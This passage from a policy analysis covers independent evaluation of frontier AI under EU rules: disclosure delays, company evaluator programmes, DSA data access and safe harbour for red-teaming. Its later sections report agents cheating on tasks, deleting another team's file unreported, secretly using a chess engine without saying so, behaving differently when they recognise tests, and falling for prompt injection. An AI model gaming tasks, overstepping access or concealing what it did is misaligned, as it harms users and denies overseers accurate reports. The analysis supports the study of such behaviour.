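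A longer delay is possible if it is "exceptionally necessary", for instance because publication would materially increase the systemic risk. This is reasonable for a working method of getting help with a biological weapon, but much harder to justify for a finding that the model deletes other people's files. The measure does not name anyone to settle disputes about the delay, so the group's best course would be to publish the finding without details an attacker could use.

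The protection also does not mention commercial retaliation, such as refusing the group access to the next model. It covers independent external evaluators, which may not include a student who tests the model through an ordinary account. It binds only signatories. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) predicts that companies that refuse to sign will need other evidence of compliance, including independent evaluations, but these companies can choose evaluators without publishing any criteria.

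### What companies have offered so far

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published terms for outside evaluators, though mainly for organisations they invite. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks for expertise in assessing frontier models, including knowledge of how evaluations go wrong. Evaluators must also be independent, which excludes anyone who holds shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic has begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and Accenture, a consulting firm. It is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face.

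Anthropic's reason for choosing a few organisations is that it cannot show the public information that would help attackers or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators with deep access can see this information and then publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. This makes sense for the details of a company's security, but it is less convincing for a test that needs only the model and its reasoning text. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight at all.

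Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI set out four areas for assessors to work on and seven principles for how they should work. One principle gives the company time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. The protocols for the November pilot at OpenAI also include disclosure periods, which would have to stay within the limit of 30 business days in any work that counts towards Measure 3.5.

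Neither programme takes open applications, so the Warsaw group could not apply. Both companies have also given researchers free API credits. These help with the cost, but they normally provide access to the same model customers use, not a helpful-only version. A signatory that offers only credits and a few invitations would have trouble showing that it follows Measure 3.5.

An auditor can check most of this quickly by looking for the criteria on the company's website and asking how many groups applied, how many got access to each version, and why the company rejected the rest. If every successful applicant had already worked with the company, it may not be using the criteria to decide who gets access.

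### Data access under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers the kind of right that the AI Act lacks, but only against very large online platforms and search engines. A delegated regulation with the detailed rules opened the route to internal data on 29 October 2025. An application goes through these steps:

1. The researcher applies to the regulator in the country where the service has its EU base. A researcher can also apply to the regulator at home, which gives a first opinion and passes the application on.
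2. The regulator vets both the person and the project. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the funding, be able to protect the data and commit to publishing the results free of charge. The project must need the data, and it must study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them.
3. The regulator has 80 working days, about four months, to decide whether to send the company a reasoned request for the data.
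4. The company provides the data or, within 15 days, asks the regulator to amend the request. It has two possible grounds: it does not have the data, or access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It must propose an alternative.
5. The regulator decides within another 15 days whether to change the request.

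Researchers can ask for data on, for example, the service's recommendations to users, its content moderation and the results of its tests of new features. The company can object but does not make the final decision. This is the main difference from Measure 3.5, under which the company selects the evaluators.

The process is slow even when everyone meets the deadlines. A group that applied on the first day might have waited until late February 2026 for a decision and until the spring for the data. That leaves little time to finish a study by December.

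A simpler right under Article 40 covers data that anyone can see on the service. Researchers at non-profit organisations can use it too, and no regulator has to vet them first. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing this access. X's terms of use prohibited eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, for example by scraping, and its application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way.

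The fine shows that the Commission will enforce researchers' access, but it came almost two years after the investigation began, too late to help anyone who had wanted to study X during the European elections of June 2024. It also provides little evidence about access to internal data, because that route had opened only five weeks before the fine.

ChatGPT will probably be the first AI chatbot that Article 40 covers, because OpenAI's extra duties as the provider of a very large search engine begin in January 2027. OpenAI's main European subsidiary is in Dublin, so the Irish regulator would presumably handle the applications. If the Warsaw group applied in the first week of January, it might have a decision around the end of April.

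The right to public data will be less useful for ChatGPT than for X, where posts are public. Conversations with a chatbot are private, so outsiders can collect little. Vetted researchers could ask for more interesting data, such as how often ChatGPT's search answers relied on each news source before an election. But Article 40 covers data, so a request to experiment on the model itself might fail. Researchers studying cheating by coding agents would also have to show that their work is connected to the search service and to a systemic risk under the DSA. None of this applies to the October model, because the California company's chatbot has no such designation.

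### Legal protection for good-faith testing

That leaves most researchers with only a customer account. Trying to defeat a model's safeguards usually breaches the terms of use, even when an academic does it. If the Warsaw group sent 1,000 disguised requests for help with a cyberattack, they would look much like a criminal's requests to the company. It could close the account halfway through the study or threaten to sue. If an agent under test reached somebody else's computer, the group might also face prosecution, and no promise from the company would bind the prosecutor.

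The adopted Act lacks the legal safe harbour that the Ada Lovelace Institute asked for, and the EU's whistleblower rules would not normally help an outside laboratory.

The best argument for a safe harbour is that, without one, careful researchers avoid the companies most likely to punish them. The least tolerant company then gets the least scrutiny and may appear to have the fewest problems. Many software companies already promise not to sue people who look for security flaws in good faith and report them responsibly. Measure 3.5 applies the same idea to selected evaluators, and a law could extend it to anyone who meets similar conditions.

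Companies' objections have mainly concerned access. A comment on an early draft of the Code in the German parliament's lobby register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, complained that giving outsiders "non-restrictive" access went far beyond current practice, in which selected assessors work under strict security and confidentiality rules. A second comment there, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2504080025*, asked for flexibility and pointed to bug bounties as another way to involve outsiders. It also warned, in an argument that helps small academic groups more than companies, that fixing evaluators' qualifications before anyone knew which ones mattered could exclude unusual but capable people.

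The security objection is strong for helpful-only versions. If each evaluator had a 1% chance per year of leaking access to a criminal, the yearly risk of a leak would be about 5% with five evaluators and about 39% with fifty. A company is right to give fewer people access to a helpful-only version than to the one on sale.

The objection is weak when applied to legal protection for people with ordinary accounts, because they can already send any request that a criminal can. A safe harbour might, however, give a criminal an excuse. The conditions in Measure 3.5 would deal with many such cases, because someone who extorts money or uses a stolen password fails them, whatever they call themselves. A court would still have some hard cases, such as a tester who publishes a working attack with barely any warning.

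If researchers registered with a company in advance, the company could more easily tell them from attackers, but it would also know which accounts to treat well. A university or the AI Office could hold the list instead and confirm a tester's identity only after the company had suspended the account. The researchers would lose a few days, but the company would not know beforehand who was testing its models.

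### What outsiders can establish about cheating

Some useful work needs no access. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 user reports of misbehaving AI agents, collected from public posts and sorted by a language model. It rates 121 of them as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and they come mostly from places where programmers post. A reader can't calculate how often the agents misbehave without knowing how many tasks they did in total. But an auditor could look for each severe report about a company's model in that company's incident log.

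A controlled test gives every model the same tasks. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026, and it covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. The Warsaw group wants to know how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, which researchers call reward hacking, and one of the benchmarks measures this. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was using and finished without reporting it.

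| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom models is far too large to be chance. No developer's own safety report could establish this gap, because each developer chooses its own tests. Two of Google's models are more than 50 percentage points apart, so the company that made a model is a poor predictor of how it behaves.

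The order near the top is much less certain. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that cheated in a fifth of its runs of a single scenario would score 0.8%, the same as Astra. Gray Swan repeated each variant five times, but this added no new situations, and a random set of 25 would miss a weakness that affects one kind of task in 100 about 78% of the time. The models may also have recognised the scenarios as tests, which greatly reduced cheating by Fable 5.2 in peralice's experiment.

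Whether a model appears to cheat can depend on how its instructions are worded. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra model had to show its "ability to play chess" against a strong program. The model secretly used a chess engine in all 20 games. After Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, it used the engine in none of five games. Part of the apparent cheating was therefore a reasonable reading of a vague instruction, but that reading does not explain why the model never mentioned the engine in its final answers.

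Even when cheating is clearly defined, someone has to notice it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs under the basic instructions. The post compares this with two earlier audits, one by the US standards institute NIST that found cheating in 0.3% of logs and another that found it in 3.4% of successful runs. The NIST figure is not directly comparable because it counts logs rather than successful runs, but differences in counting are unlikely to explain all of the gap. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) argues more generally that a safety claim can be no more reliable than the test behind it.

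*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in its tasks so that a program can detect when a model uses one. This avoids relying on human reviewers or AI judges, both of which can be wrong, but it works only for the planted loopholes. Efroni also released all the test environments and transcripts, which lets anyone repeat the work but may let developers train models on them. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to prevent that, so outsiders have to trust its scoring.

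That makes Gray Swan's own interests important. It funds its own public tests and keeps editorial control of the results, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. It also has a written policy on conflicts of interest. But it sells private evaluations to AI developers, and it developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it ranks. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and an OpenAI model came first. These ties don't show that any score is wrong, but they are a good reason for someone else to run a similar test.

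A low cheating score is also weak evidence about other risks. In Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, Google's newest models were among the best. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had a 94.3% chance of falling for at least one of 15 attacks. If the attacks were independent, a success rate of about 17% each would produce that figure.

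A public test like this can give the AI Office a reason to question a company about cheating, but it can't show whether the company knew about the cheating, told the office or took adequate measures against it. If the California company reported cheating in 2% of runs in its Model Report and the Warsaw group measured 30% on the version on sale, the office could demand the transcripts behind the 2%. The group should keep its own transcripts, because the company will want to see them.
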